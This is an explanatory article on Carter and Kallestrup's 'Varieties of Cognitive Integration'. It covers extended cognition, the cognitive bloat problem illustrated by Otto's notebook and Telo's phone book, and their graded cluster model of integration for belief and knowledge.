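# J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup's "Varieties of Cognitive Integration"

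## Extended cognition and the problem of too many beliefs

*Varieties of Cognitive Integration* is a paper by the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, who were at the universities of Glasgow and Copenhagen when they wrote it. *Noûs* published it in 2020 (volume 54, issue 4, pages 867–890). The paper is about things people think with, such as notebooks, phones, smartwatches and, in some imagined cases, brain chips. Carter and Kallestrup ask when such a thing becomes part of a person's thinking, and when the person can know something through it. They answer that integration comes in degrees, and that the conditions that determine the degree vary from case to case.

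The paper joins two debates. The first, in philosophy of mind, is about where the mind ends. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defend the traditional view that cognitive processes such as remembering take place inside the head. On this view, a phone that stores appointments is only a tool its owner consults. Defenders of extended cognition hold that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's cognitive processes, so the appointments in the phone may be part of the owner's memory.

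Epistemologists, by contrast, debate what a true belief needs to count as knowledge, since a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Many say the belief must come at least partly from the knower's own abilities. So it matters to them, too, whether a phone is part of its owner's abilities. Yet they wrote almost nothing about extended cognition before 2010.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind*, by Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), makes the best-known case for extended cognition, starting with the video game Tetris. Players have to fit falling shapes into slots. They can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it replaces some of the rotation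 they would otherwise do in imagination.

Suppose a future player has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's rotations are as cognitive as ordinary mental rotation. But the button and screen carry out the same sort of computation. If the implant's rotations are cognitive, it is hard to see why theirs aren't, unless being inside the skull matters in itself, which is the point in dispute.

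They draw the parity principle from cases like this. If a part of the world functions as a process that we would accept without hesitation as cognitive if it happened inside the head, then that part is part of the cognitive process. The principle does not require an outside process to work the way a brain does. In *Supersizing the mind*, Clark likens it to a veil of ignorance, under which we judge a process by what it does without considering where it happens.

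In an example from Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, one that a person holds without currently thinking of it. Most of a person's beliefs are dispositional at any given moment. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks up what he needs. He also hears of the exhibition, finds "53rd Street" in the notebook and walks there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and that his belief was stored in his notebook.

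The usual objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Clark and Chalmers reply that we could equally say Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and then consulted her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook as constantly and unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, so the extra step explains nothing in his case either.

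The argument rests on common-sense functionalism, the view that a state is a memory or a belief because of what it does (what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, how it connects with other mental states), not because of its material or location. Wadham argues in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* that the relevant kind of functionalism does not imply an extended mind at all, contrary to what Clark claims. Mark Sprevak, whom Wadham also criticises, had argued that Clark's reasoning leads to an absurdly large extended mind.

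### Telo's phone book

Carter and Kallestrup focus on the worry that the reasoning proves too much, and they illustrate it with a character of their own, Telo, who has a healthy memory. He keeps a Verizon phone book in the desk drawer by his telephone and looks up a number when he wants to call someone, so he doesn't have to memorise everybody's number.

The Otto argument also applies to Telo. The plumber's number is in the book before Telo looks. He finds it when he needs it, believes it, and acts on it by dialling. If that was enough for Otto to have believed the museum's address before he looked it up, then Telo already believed the plumber's number too. The same reasoning applies to every other entry in the book, so Telo would believe all of them, including the numbers of thousands of people he has never heard of.

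This is the problem of cognitive bloat, and both sides of the debate regard the result as very surprising, if not unacceptable. The problem extends beyond phone books. Carter and Kallestrup quote Sean Allen-Hermanson, who asks why the internet, or even the parts of the natural world that supply information, should not also count as part of one's mind.

The problem remains even though Telo would believe any entry he read, because being disposed to believe something is different from believing it. Someone who would agree, if asked, that no giraffe has ever been mayor of Lisbon need not have believed it all along. Carter and Kallestrup grant that Telo has the disposition but deny that he already has the beliefs, since he has only ever thought about a few of the entries. Defenders of extended cognition therefore need a principled way to count the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs without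 also counting those in Telo's phone book.

### Clark's trust-and-glue conditions

Clark's way is to put conditions on the outside resource. Clark and Chalmers had already picked out the features of Otto's case that made it persuasive. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, turned them into three criteria, now known as the trust-and-glue conditions:

1. The resource must be "reliably available and typically invoked."
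2. Whatever the user retrieves from it must be "more-or-less automatically endorsed." Clark explains that the user should not normally subject it to critical scrutiny, and should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory.
3. The information in it must be "easily accessible as and when required."

Carter and Kallestrup work with these conditions throughout their paper, but they took them from Clark.

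"Reliably" in condition (1) concerns availability. Epistemologists usually call a source reliable when it tends to give true answers, but Clark's condition doesn't require that. A notebook full of mistakes meets it, provided that the owner always has it to hand and habitually uses it. Clark and Chalmers rely on this when they imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. They say that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, so his notebook still counts as his memory even though it is wrong.

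"Trust" needs the same care. Condition (2) requires the user to believe the entry without checking it, whether or not the entry deserves to be believed. Clark says that if Otto began to suspect, even mistakenly, that someone was tampering with his notebook, and grew cautious about using it, the notebook would no longer count so clearly as part of his mind. So a notebook can stop counting as part of its owner's mind even though it is perfectly accurate, or keep counting even though it is inaccurate, depending on whether he trusts it.

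According to Clark, Otto's notebook and the rotation implant meet these conditions, but a book in one's home library does not. He thinks mobile access to Google fails condition (2), since people do not automatically believe what a search turns up. Other people usually fail to meet the conditions, though in rare cases they might.

Telo also seems to fail conditions (1) and (3), because his phone book stays in a drawer and he consults it only now and then, and rather deliberately. On a generous reading, though, he meets all three conditions. He needs numbers when he is about to make a call, and the drawer is next to the telephone. At those moments he does turn to the book, finds the number easily, and dials it without a second thought. Carter and Kallestrup add that we could redescribe the case so that the phone book is as available and accessible to Telo as the notebook is to Otto.

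Robert Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, had already made the same point using directory assistance, the telephone service that gives out listed numbers. The operator is always a call away and supplies the number without difficulty, and callers believe what they hear. By the three conditions, nearly every adult with a telephone would have a true belief about the phone number of every person listed. Rupert calls that absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

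### Past endorsement, and what it costs

What separates Otto from Telo, on the face of it, is history. Otto wrote his entries himself, having accepted each one when he did so. Telo had no hand in the phone book. Clark and Chalmers noticed this feature of Otto's case in 1998, and it supplies a fourth condition, which Carter and Kallestrup word as follows:

4. "That any information retrieved is information originally endorsed at the point of entry."

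The past-endorsement condition gives the right verdicts. Telo had not endorsed the plumber's number before he looked it up, so he did not yet believe it. But Clark and Chalmers were never comfortable with the condition. People can perhaps acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without consciously endorsing them. If beliefs inside the head don't require past endorsement, it seems arbitrary to require it for beliefs in a notebook. However, Clark later warned that dropping the condition invites an "unwelcome explosion" of dispositional beliefs.

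Rupert argues that defenders of extended cognition face a problem whether or not they keep condition (4). If they drop it, they must count the directory's entries as beliefs. Keeping it undercuts their reason for extending the mind, which was that the boundary between organism and world doesn't matter much. Conscious endorsement happens inside the organism, so if a written entry can become a belief only after being endorsed, that boundary matters a great deal.

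Rupert admits that one can consistently hold that some parts of cognition lie outside the body while giving the inside a privileged role. But he sees a more conservative rival that also fits the facts, the hypothesis of embedded cognition, on which thinking depends heavily on outside props without including them. If inner consciousness has final authority, it is natural to say that Otto uses a notebook, much as a carpenter uses a saw. This is also the common-sense view, and Rupert thinks we should not overturn it without gaining something by doing so.

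Two weaker alternatives to (4) work only if the person has also grasped the information, which brings the inner act back. William Lycan suggested to Rupert that the person need only have caused the entries to be there. Rupert answers that a single keystroke can create an enormous database whose contents its creator has never seen. Clark had proposed that the resource be personally tailored to its user. On that condition, a king who ordered his subjects to compile a telephone directory for him would come to believe everything in it.

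In reply, Clark (2007), in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, concedes the privilege but denies that it matters. As Carter and Kallestrup report his position, human cognition is "organism-centred" but not "organism-bound". The brain and nervous system remain its core and most active part, but the process can still extend into the notebook. Clark compares this to deliberate reasoning in language, which depends on more basic skills of recognising patterns. We probably could not reason in words without those skills, but nobody infers that reasoning in words is not real thinking.

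The comparison shows that something can depend on a core and still be a proper part of the mind, but Rupert could accept this and still call the notebook a tool. The disagreement then depends on whether cognitive science explains more by treating person and notebook as one system. Clark describes this as an empirical bet, and Carter and Kallestrup do not try to settle it. They do soften condition (4) slightly by noting that endorsing an entry may require only accepting it rather than believing it outright.

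### TrueTemp and the ability condition

So far the question has been what Otto and Telo believe. If some of the information stored in a person's devices does count as belief, and is true, does the person also know it?

Many epistemologists accept an ability condition on knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if their belief is true at least partly because of their own cognitive ability. Carter and Kallestrup adopt this modest version, while some philosophers, including John Greco and Ernest Sosa, require ability to be the main reason the person is right.

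The standard illustration is Keith Lehrer's Mr TrueTemp, who has a temperature-detecting device in his head that he doesn't know about. The device regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature around him, but he cannot say why he has them. If knowledge is simply true belief from a reliable process (reliable here meaning accurate), then TrueTemp knows the temperature. Almost no mainstream epistemologist accepts that verdict. His beliefs are true because of the device, which is not part of any ability of his.

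TrueTemp arguably meets Clark's conditions (1), (2) and (3), since his device is always available and in use, he believes its output automatically, and he has that output whenever he needs it. Yet he still doesn't know how warm it is. That makes bloat a problem for epistemologists as well. Phone books are mostly accurate, so if Telo believed everything in his, and true belief from an accurate source were enough for knowledge, he would know the number of nearly everyone in town. The ability condition offers a way to avoid this result, but only once someone has explained what makes a device part of a person's ability to know. Carter and Kallestrup suspect that this takes more than making the device part of the person's thinking.

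## Integration for thinking and integration for knowledge

Carter and Kallestrup distinguish two ways a device might be integrated. It is metaphysically integrated when it is part of a person's cognitive process, as Otto's notebook is supposed to be part of his remembering. It is epistemically integrated when it is part of an ability that can give the person knowledge, though it need not do so every time. People with healthy memories, for example, sometimes have good reason to doubt a particular thing they seem to remember, and then they don't know it. An epistemically integrated notebook would have the same limits.

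On the simplest view, which Carter and Kallestrup call the univocal view, a device is metaphysically integrated if and only if it is epistemically integrated. If that is right, philosophers of mind and epistemologists need only one account of integration. It would also follow that once Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his memory, he can know what is in it just as Inga knows what she remembers.

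### The case for a single standard

The main evidence for the univocal view comes from the case of TrueTemp. The thermometer in his head has no connection with the rest of his psychology, which seems to explain both why it isn't part of his mind and why he deserves no credit for being right about the temperature. If the thermometer nevertheless meets Clark's conditions (1) to (3), a defender of the univocal view can reply that those conditions are too weak for integration of either kind.

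The parity principle also favours a single standard. As Pritchard (2018) puts the argument in *Extended virtue epistemology*, some people use a device in a way that is functionally on a par with their use of a natural faculty. If they can gain knowledge by using the faculty, they should be able to gain it by using the device too.

Orestis Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, tries to identify the missing connection. He takes two examples from John Greco. A man has a brain lesion that reliably causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion, and a student in a maths test picks the correct algorithm on a whim. Both reach the truth by a reliable process, yet neither seems to know. The lesion is too strange, since the belief it produces is at odds with everything else the man thinks. The student's method is too fleeting, since she could as easily have picked a wrong algorithm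 and has no habit of using the correct one that would help her notice when it fails.

According to Palermos, both processes lack cooperative interaction with the rest of the person's cognitive system. When a process does interact in this way, someone who wants to believe the truth will notice if it goes wrong. They can therefore trust it as long as they have no doubts about it, and they need no beliefs about whether or why it is reliable. Palermos points out that some philosophers of mind use much the same test for whether a tool is part of a mind, namely whether the tool and its user affect each other through feedback loops. If so, the same interaction accounts for both kinds of integration.

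Palermos also tries to match Clark's three conditions to what epistemologists require, but this argument is weaker, because Clark requires the user to trust the resource, whereas knowledge requires the resource to be accurate. He answers that someone who habitually used an inaccurate resource would have noticed its mistakes. Users often would, but not if the mistakes aren't apparent or the device is too new to have a track record.

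Palermos also has an argument about instruments such as microscopes. A novice with a working instrument will eventually learn to find out truths with it, but an expert with a faulty one will find them out only by luck. So the instrument explains most of why the user's belief is true, and if knowledge has to come from the knower's ability, the instrument must be part of that ability. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that ability must be the main reason the person is right. It has less force against the modest ability condition that Carter and Kallestrup accept, which requires only that the user's skill contribute to the belief's being true, so the microscope can remain a tool.

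### The Memoraid

We have a general reason to expect knowledge to require more than belief does, since whoever knows something also believes it, but people believe many things they don't know. Carter and Kallestrup add that an ability can give knowledge only if it reliably produces true beliefs. But their main argument against the univocal view uses an imagined case.

Otto\*, like Otto, has Alzheimer's disease. While he is asleep, surgeons install a chip called the Memoraid in his prefrontal cortex. From then on the chip stores what he learns and supplies it when he needs it. To him this feels exactly like ordinary remembering. His family has decided not to tell him about the chip, and he has never heard of the technology, so he goes on believing that he stores everything in his brain. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

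1. The chip does for Otto\* what the notebook does for Otto. So if the notebook is part of Otto's memory, the chip is part of Otto\*'s.
2. Otto\* is in the same position as TrueTemp, since he gets his beliefs from a reliable device he doesn't know about. TrueTemp doesn't know the temperature, so Otto\* doesn't know what the chip tells him.
3. The chip is therefore metaphysically integrated without being epistemically integrated, and the univocal view is false.

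The first premise is conditional, so anyone who thinks Otto's notebook is a mere tool need not accept the rest of the argument. If the notebook is part of his mind, it is hard to see why the chip would not be, since it is inside his head and he uses it without effort. Carter and Kallestrup say that doubting the chip means doubting the notebook too, along with the functionalism behind both. They later qualify the premise, judging the chip to be well short of fully integrated into his memory.

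The second premise is more open to dispute. TrueTemp's thermometer gives him a new power, whereas the Memoraid only replaces one that Otto\* has been losing. Carter and Kallestrup reply that philosophers don't usually make integration depend on this difference. They add that a Memoraid that never erred, or at least erred less than a healthy memory, would be an enhancement too. This is a fair reply, but it changes the example. Readers who think that Otto\* knows things through the original, merely restorative chip have been given no reason to change their minds.

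A more serious objection is that ordinary memory doesn't require any awareness of how it works. Inga can know the museum's address even if she has no idea, or the wrong idea, which parts of her brain store it, so it's unclear why Otto\* should need to be better informed. Carter and Kallestrup answer that memory and perception belong to a small group of basic ways of forming beliefs, which give a person some justification by default. For perception, they cite Peter Graham's explanation that it has the function of reliably producing true beliefs because doing so is part of why it has persisted. The Memoraid is a new kind of process with no such history, and epistemologists wouldn't count it as basic.

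This answer depends heavily on the chip being new. Hadeel Naeem (2020), in *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, agrees that Otto\* doesn't know the museum's address when he first retrieves it from the chip, but she thinks this is because he lacks practice. After months or years of use, the chip would form enough links with his other faculties for him to notice if it malfunctioned, and then it could give him knowledge even if nobody ever told him about it. If Naeem is right, the Memoraid case still counts against the univocal view, because the chip is part of his memory from the first day but a source of knowledge only later. However, the case no longer shows that he has to find out about the chip to gain knowledge from it.

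### Endorsing the device

Carter and Kallestrup think he does have to find out, or at least to stop believing that his memories come from somewhere else. They add two conditions to the four already on the table:

5. The user endorses the device's existence as a source of their beliefs.
6. The user endorses the device's reliability.

Otto\* can meet conditions (2) and (4), which concern the information itself, without suspecting that there is a chip. Condition (5) requires him to recognise where his beliefs come from, and (6) requires him to endorse the chip's reliability, meaning its accuracy. If his doctors told him about the chip but not whether it worked, he could meet (5) and still fail (6). Endorsing a device's accuracy doesn't make it accurate, so (6) adds to the requirement that the device really be reliable. Carter and Kallestrup also apply (5) to some cases of mere belief, but they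 reserve (6) for knowledge.

They leave open what endorsement involves, including what kind of conscious experience it takes, so it is hard to judge the obvious objection that (6) requires too much reflection from a knower. Many epistemologists are externalists, who hold that a person can know something without being able to say, or even find out by reflection, what justifies the belief. A small child who sees a dog in the room knows it is there, though she has no opinion about whether eyesight is reliable.

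Carter and Kallestrup answer that most externalists now accept the ability condition, and that TrueTemp could meet it only by endorsing his device's reliability and so taking ownership of it. The first claim is right, but the second doesn't follow from it. Even if a device must be more than reliable to be part of someone's ability, the person may not have to endorse its reliability.

Pritchard describes a less demanding way. What a person sees can prompt a memory, which changes where they look next. When sight and memory conflict, the person discounts one of them or waits for more evidence. On his account, a device that interacts with the person's other faculties like this can become one of their abilities, even if they have no independent grounds for relying on it. He also thinks that requiring such grounds would be self-defeating. If someone counts as knowing what is on their phone only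 because they have checked its track record, their knowledge rests on the checking, and the phone is an instrument again. If endorsement in (6) means having grounds of this kind, the condition turns extended knowledge into ordinary knowledge. If it means something more like untroubled confidence, (6) is much easier to meet but adds less to the automatic trust that (2) already requires.

### Clark's hygiene dilemma

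Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, makes a similar point against Pritchard himself. Pritchard (2010) had retold the story of Otto so that Otto notices his memory is fading and decides to keep a notebook to make up for it. Pritchard gave him credit for this, and said it would be hard to see why Otto's beliefs were knowledge if he had no awareness of what made them reliable. Clark replies that he and Chalmers deliberately left this awareness out of their original story. People normally just remember, without encountering their own memory as an object and wondering how far to trust it.

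So there is a dilemma. If Otto checks his notebook and handles it with care, which Clark calls practising epistemic hygiene, it looks like an outside tool. If he uses it as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, he seems to be doing nothing that would earn him knowledge. Clark thinks even Palermos demands too much by requiring that Otto be able to become aware that the notebook is unreliable in some circumstances.

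Clark proposes that the brain does the checking below the level of awareness. He draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and, as part of this, estimates how reliable each source of information is, a process called precision estimation. The brain then relies on the sources it rates highly and ignores the others. A notebook or a chip could pass this check without its owner having to think about it.

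Naeem thinks the dilemma doesn't call for anything so radical. It is a problem for people who want the same conditions to make a device both part of a mind and a source of knowledge. She sees no reason to want that, since plenty of cognition, such as finding one's way to the kitchen, doesn't aim at knowledge. Her point is correct, but it isn't enough to resolve the dilemma. If knowledge requires everything that thinking requires and something more, the extra requirement must be compatible with seamless use, and Clark claims it isn't.

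Her other point does answer the charge. On the sort of account Pritchard and Palermos give, Otto only needs to be in a position to notice a fault. As long as the notebook works, he may never think about its reliability, so nothing interrupts his use of it. The monitoring already goes on in the background, and the account adds only that he would notice a failure.

Naeem also argues that Clark's alternative fails on its own terms. In *What "Extended Me" Knows* Clark develops Pritchard's example of Temp, who forms beliefs about the temperature by reading a broken thermometer. Temp is usually right, because a hidden helper adjusts the room to match the reading. Clark imagines that the helper takes Wednesdays off, and that Temp notices his projects going wrong on Wednesdays and stops trusting the thermometer then. Clark later uses Temp to illustrate the predictive brain, but in Naeem's view a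 failing process still ends with the person becoming aware of counterevidence, as in Pritchard's account. If the brain's own checks were sufficient, it shouldn't matter whether Temp himself noticed anything.

She returns to the subject in *Is a subpersonal virtue epistemology possible?* (2023), where she argues that precision estimation is far more common than epistemic responsibility. Her thesis gives the example of how the brain handles information about wavelengths of light, which happens well before there are any beliefs to be responsible for. Clark could perhaps say that precision estimation amounts to responsibility only when it governs how a person forms beliefs. But he would then need to explain why it is the person's own achievement in that case but only a mechanism in every other.

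Carter and Kallestrup don't discuss the dilemma in their paper, although (5) and (6) invite it. Their best answer is probably that endorsing a device is different from inspecting it. Naeem imagines a version of the Memoraid story in which the doctors do tell the patient about his chip. At first he uses it carefully, so he can know things through it but fails condition (2). Later he stops thinking about it, and it then meets both standards. Clark can hardly object, since he says a reflective stage does no harm as long as Otto doesn't stay in it.

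### Dualism

Someone who accepts the Memoraid argument may want to replace the univocal view with what Carter and Kallestrup call dualism. A dualist gives one set of necessary and sufficient conditions for being part of a cognitive process, and a slightly stricter set, which includes all of the first, for being part of an ability that gives knowledge. Carter and Kallestrup mention a more extreme version, on which the two sets have nothing in common, but dismiss it as implausible. They think the ordinary version improves on the univocal view, but also reject it, for two reasons.

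The first objection to dualism is that philosophers have a poor record of finding necessary and sufficient conditions for anything interesting. Their attempts to define knowledge, causation and moral goodness have each met counterexamples, as have the repaired definitions. Carter and Kallestrup see no sign that integration will be different. This is more a reason for pessimism than an argument against dualism, since a dualist with a promising list of conditions could reasonably ask for a counterexample to it.

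The second reason is better. The things a person might think with differ greatly in what they are made of and what they do, and Carter and Kallestrup find it incredible that one list of conditions should fit them all. Condition (4), for example, makes sense for a notebook or a memory chip, which stores information for later use, but not for TrueTemp's thermometer, since he never entered any temperatures. Including (4) would prevent any device of that sort from being part of anyone's thinking, but without it the dualist needs another way to exclude Telo's phone book.

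## Integration by degrees: the cluster model

Carter and Kallestrup return to the functionalism behind the original argument about Otto instead of drawing up a better list of conditions. On that view, Otto's notebook is part of his memory if it plays the role that memory plays in people without Alzheimer's. They describe this role by a cluster of conditions, and a device can meet more or fewer of them.

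### Defining memory by its role

Carter and Kallestrup take the method from the philosopher David Lewis, who introduces it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective tells a group of people in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X fired three shots through the French windows, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can work out what the names mean, since X is whoever did the things that X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If they discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this, and that no other three people did, it follows that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

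Lewis thinks that words for mental states get their meanings in the same way. The story in this case is everyday psychology, a collection of platitudes about what causes mental states and what they cause in turn. A platitude, in his sense, is something that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Carter and Kallestrup set out the method for a mental term t roughly as follows:

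1. Combine all the platitudes about t into one long sentence, T(t).
2. Replace t with a variable, to get ∃x T(x), or "there is something of which all this is true". Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence.
3. Define t as the one thing that fits: t = the x such that T(x). If nothing fits, or several things do, t refers to nothing.

Memory is then whatever plays the memory role, and it takes research to find out what that is. In most people it is the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex. In Otto, according to Carter and Kallestrup, it is the notebook together with parts of his brain. Since the definition requires a single thing, they let it pick out different things in different species, or even different people.

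Robert Rupert objected that ordinary people also accept platitudes that exclude notebooks, for instance that your memory of a football game is not something you can see with the naked eye. Carter and Kallestrup reply that this platitude has nothing to do with what memory causes or what causes it, so it doesn't belong in the definition. Lewis gives them some support, since his platitudes are mostly about causes and effects. But they then attribute any remaining resistance to error or to prejudice in favour of biology, when the two sides disagree about whether favouring biology is a prejudice.

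### From a cluster to a scale

The definition is too strict, because one false platitude would mean that nobody had a memory. Lewis considers a detective who says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of no one, but the names still refer to Plum, Peacock and Mustard, who fit it closely enough. So Carter and Kallestrup, following Lewis, require only that most of the platitudes be true.

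Ordinary memory needs this leniency. In his blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, which he and Chalmers debated in the comments, Aizawa describes a quiz player who has the word "koala" on the tip of her tongue. The word fails condition (3) because she can't retrieve it when she needs it, but it is plausibly still in her memory.

Carter and Kallestrup apply the same idea to integration. Suppose there are only three conditions, C1, C2 and C3 (perhaps Clark's). In the simplest version of the model, a resource is integrated if and only if it meets at least two of them. A notebook might qualify by meeting C1 and C2, and a healthy person's brain by meeting C1 and C3. The same cluster covers both, so there is as much reason to count Otto's notebook as part of a memory as there is to count anyone's hippocampus.

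This version is all-or-nothing. A device that meets one condition isn't integrated at all, and a device that meets two is as integrated as one that meets three. Carter and Kallestrup think this is acceptable when the question is whether a physical state realises a mental state, since it either does or doesn't. They think integration comes in degrees, so they replace the rule with a scale. If a device that meets one condition is integrated to degree n, one that meets two is integrated to degree n+1, and one that meets all three to degree n+2. No number marks the point at which a device becomes integrated.

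Carter and Kallestrup also allow some conditions to count for more than others. If C2 matters more than C1 in a given case, a device that meets C2 and C3 is more integrated than one that meets C1 and C3, and even a device that meets only C2 might be. On their view, the weights depend on the cognitive system, since being part of someone's memory is different from being part of their perception.

The model still treats each condition as either met or unmet. This is strange, because Clark's conditions themselves come in degrees. Otto might have his notebook with him nearly always or only on weekdays, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two.

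### Weighing the notebook against the phone book

Carter and Kallestrup test the model on two altered cases. Otto\*\* has a notebook like Otto's, but he seldom uses it, because his illness and his entries concern only minor parts of his life. Telo\* carries his phone book everywhere and believes its entries without hesitation. If Clark's three conditions were necessary and sufficient, they would exclude the notebook and include the phone book, and both results seem wrong.

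Adding condition (4), that the user endorsed the information when it was entered, helps only if this condition counts for more than the others. Carter and Kallestrup don't assign numbers, so the scores below are illustrative.

| Resource | Conditions met | Score if each counts 1 | Score if (4) counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | (1), (2), (3), (4) | 4 | 6 |
| Otto\*\*'s notebook | (2), (3), (4) | 3 | 5 |
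| Telo\*'s phone book | (1), (2), (3) | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, Otto\*\* and Telo\* tie, so the cluster model gives no basis for saying that one has beliefs stored in his book and the other doesn't. Separating them requires unequal weights, and any weight above 1 for condition (4) breaks the tie in favour of Otto\*\*.

Carter and Kallestrup have a good reason to give past acceptance more weight than how often the person consults the book. Memory preserves beliefs, and a person can't normally remember believing something they never accepted.

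Perhaps, though, the phone book produces beliefs in Telo\* instead of preserving them. Carter and Kallestrup deny that it could produce beliefs about every number at once, including those he has never looked up, because dispositional beliefs need somewhere to be stored. This reply is weak, since a phone book can store phone numbers. The phone book lacks any past endorsement by Telo\*, however, so the argument still depends on (4).

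Carter and Kallestrup find it more plausible that Telo\* forms beliefs one at a time, about the entries he reads, and stores them in his own brain. The phone book is then part of how he acquires beliefs, as an eye is, and (4) no longer applies. So the book can be well integrated into his way of forming beliefs even if it is poorly integrated into his memory.

### TrueTemp and the Memoraid

For devices that produce beliefs, Carter and Kallestrup add condition (5), which requires that the user endorse the device's existence as a source of their beliefs. Telo\* meets this condition because he knows he is using a phone book. TrueTemp does not, because he doesn't know about his thermometer. So the phone book in Telo\*'s hand is more integrated into his thinking than the thermometer in TrueTemp's head is into TrueTemp's, a result that anyone who wants to ignore location should welcome.

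Carter and Kallestrup go further and say that the thermometer is too poorly integrated for TrueTemp to have dispositional beliefs about the temperature. That is hard to reconcile with the original case, in which the device regularly gives him accurate beliefs. If he lacks those beliefs, the case is much less useful for showing what knowledge requires beyond belief.

Carter and Kallestrup think that (4) and (5) both apply to the Memoraid and carry considerable weight. Otto\* meets (4) but fails (5), so they conclude that the chip is much less integrated into his memory than Otto's notebook is into Otto's.

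This creates two difficulties. The first is that Otto\*'s chip and Telo\*'s phone book can get the same score. Suppose that (4) and (5) each count 3, and (1) to (3) count 1 each. Otto's notebook scores 9, and the chip, which fails only (5), scores 6. But the phone book, considered as a memory, also scores 6, because it fails only (4). If 6 is too low for Telo\* to count as believing everything in the book, it is too low for Otto\* to count as believing what is on his chip. Carter and Kallestrup can avoid this by giving (4) more weight than (5), and their point about remembering gives them some reason to do so.

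The other difficulty is that their argument against the univocal view depended on the chip being part of Otto\*'s memory, just as the notebook is part of Otto's, while failing to give Otto\* knowledge. But his ignorance of the chip now counts against both kinds of integration. A defender of the univocal view could say that the chip is partly integrated in both ways, so the case doesn't show one kind of integration without the other.

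The argument still works if the chip is integrated enough for belief but not for knowledge, and meeting (4) may integrate it to that degree. The patient whose doctors tell him about the chip but not whether it works would be a clearer case, since he fails only (6), which requires endorsing the chip's reliability. But his case would persuade only people who already accept that knowledge requires (6).

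### Where the weights come from

Carter and Kallestrup cite their model's intuitively correct verdicts on such a variety of cases as evidence for it. But a model with adjustable weights can be made to fit almost any set of verdicts, so the fit is good evidence only if there are independent reasons for the weights. There is such a reason for the weight given to (4), in the nature of remembering.

The case for (5) is shakier. Carter and Kallestrup introduce it because someone who doesn't know where his beliefs come from is in a poor position to rely on them. That is a reason to doubt that he has knowledge, but it is less clear why it should make the device less a part of his thinking. They maintain that ordinary people would accept all six conditions on reflection, once scientists and philosophers had refined them. Perhaps people would accept (4). But many people have been wrong about which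 organ they remember with, and nobody concludes that their memories were less a part of their minds.

Some ways of measuring integration don't require choosing weights. Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, starts with groups of mechanisms that have contributed to some kind of intelligent behaviour, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. For each mechanism in a group, he asks how likely it is to contribute to that behaviour when the rest of the group does. He ranks these probabilities and looks for a natural gap between the high and low ones. Mechanisms that appear often enough above the gap make up the person's cognitive system, whether they are inside or outside the body.

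Rupert's measure has its own uncertainties, since he grants that there may be several gaps. He also wants to know what belongs to a person's cognitive system as a whole, whereas Carter and Kallestrup ask about particular systems such as memory. So they couldn't simply adopt his probabilities as their weights, but his proposal shows what a less flexible theory would look like.

The choice of conditions matters as much as their weights. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) also treats integration as a matter of degree, but it puts notebooks at the lowest of five levels and classes them as tools. A system becomes part of a user's cognition only at a score of 0.2, when user and system begin to adapt to each other, and a notebook doesn't adapt to its user. Two theories that treat integration as a matter of degree can therefore differ on whether Otto's notebook is part of his cognition.

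### A threshold for belief

Carter and Kallestrup deny that there is a point on the scale at which a device becomes integrated. Yet they say that Telo\* doesn't believe what is in his phone book because the phone book isn't sufficiently integrated. "Sufficiently" implies a threshold.

Carter and Kallestrup answer that the scale measures integration, not belief or knowledge, and they leave open whether a cluster model would suit those too. Integration can come in degrees even if belief doesn't, just as height comes in degrees and a fairground ride can still have a minimum height. But cognitive bloat is a problem about belief, so to solve it we need to know how much integration belief requires, and the model doesn't specify this.

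In a footnote, Carter and Kallestrup come close to replacing the threshold with a plain requirement, saying that dispositional beliefs require past endorsement. If so, (4) is a necessary condition for having beliefs stored in a device, and Telo\* would lack them however well the phone book met the other conditions. That would solve the problem of the phone book, but without any appeal to degrees.

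They could instead allow borderline cases of belief itself. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers denies that he and Clark were offering necessary or sufficient conditions, and quotes their 1998 statement that in stranger cases the notion of belief "gradually falls off". In intermediate cases, they wrote, there may be no fact about whether a person believes something, or the answer may vary with the context. This is already close to a cluster view, though it has no weights and doesn't treat knowledge separately. But allowing borderline cases would only reduce the problem of bloat, since Telo\* might then be a borderline believer of thousands of phone numbers, which is not much better than believing them.

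### Rivals with the same conditions

Carter and Kallestrup consider the objection that, since the cluster model relies so heavily on conditions (4), (5) and (6), a defender of the univocal view or a dualist might simply adopt them. They argue that the cluster model makes better use of the conditions than either rival can.

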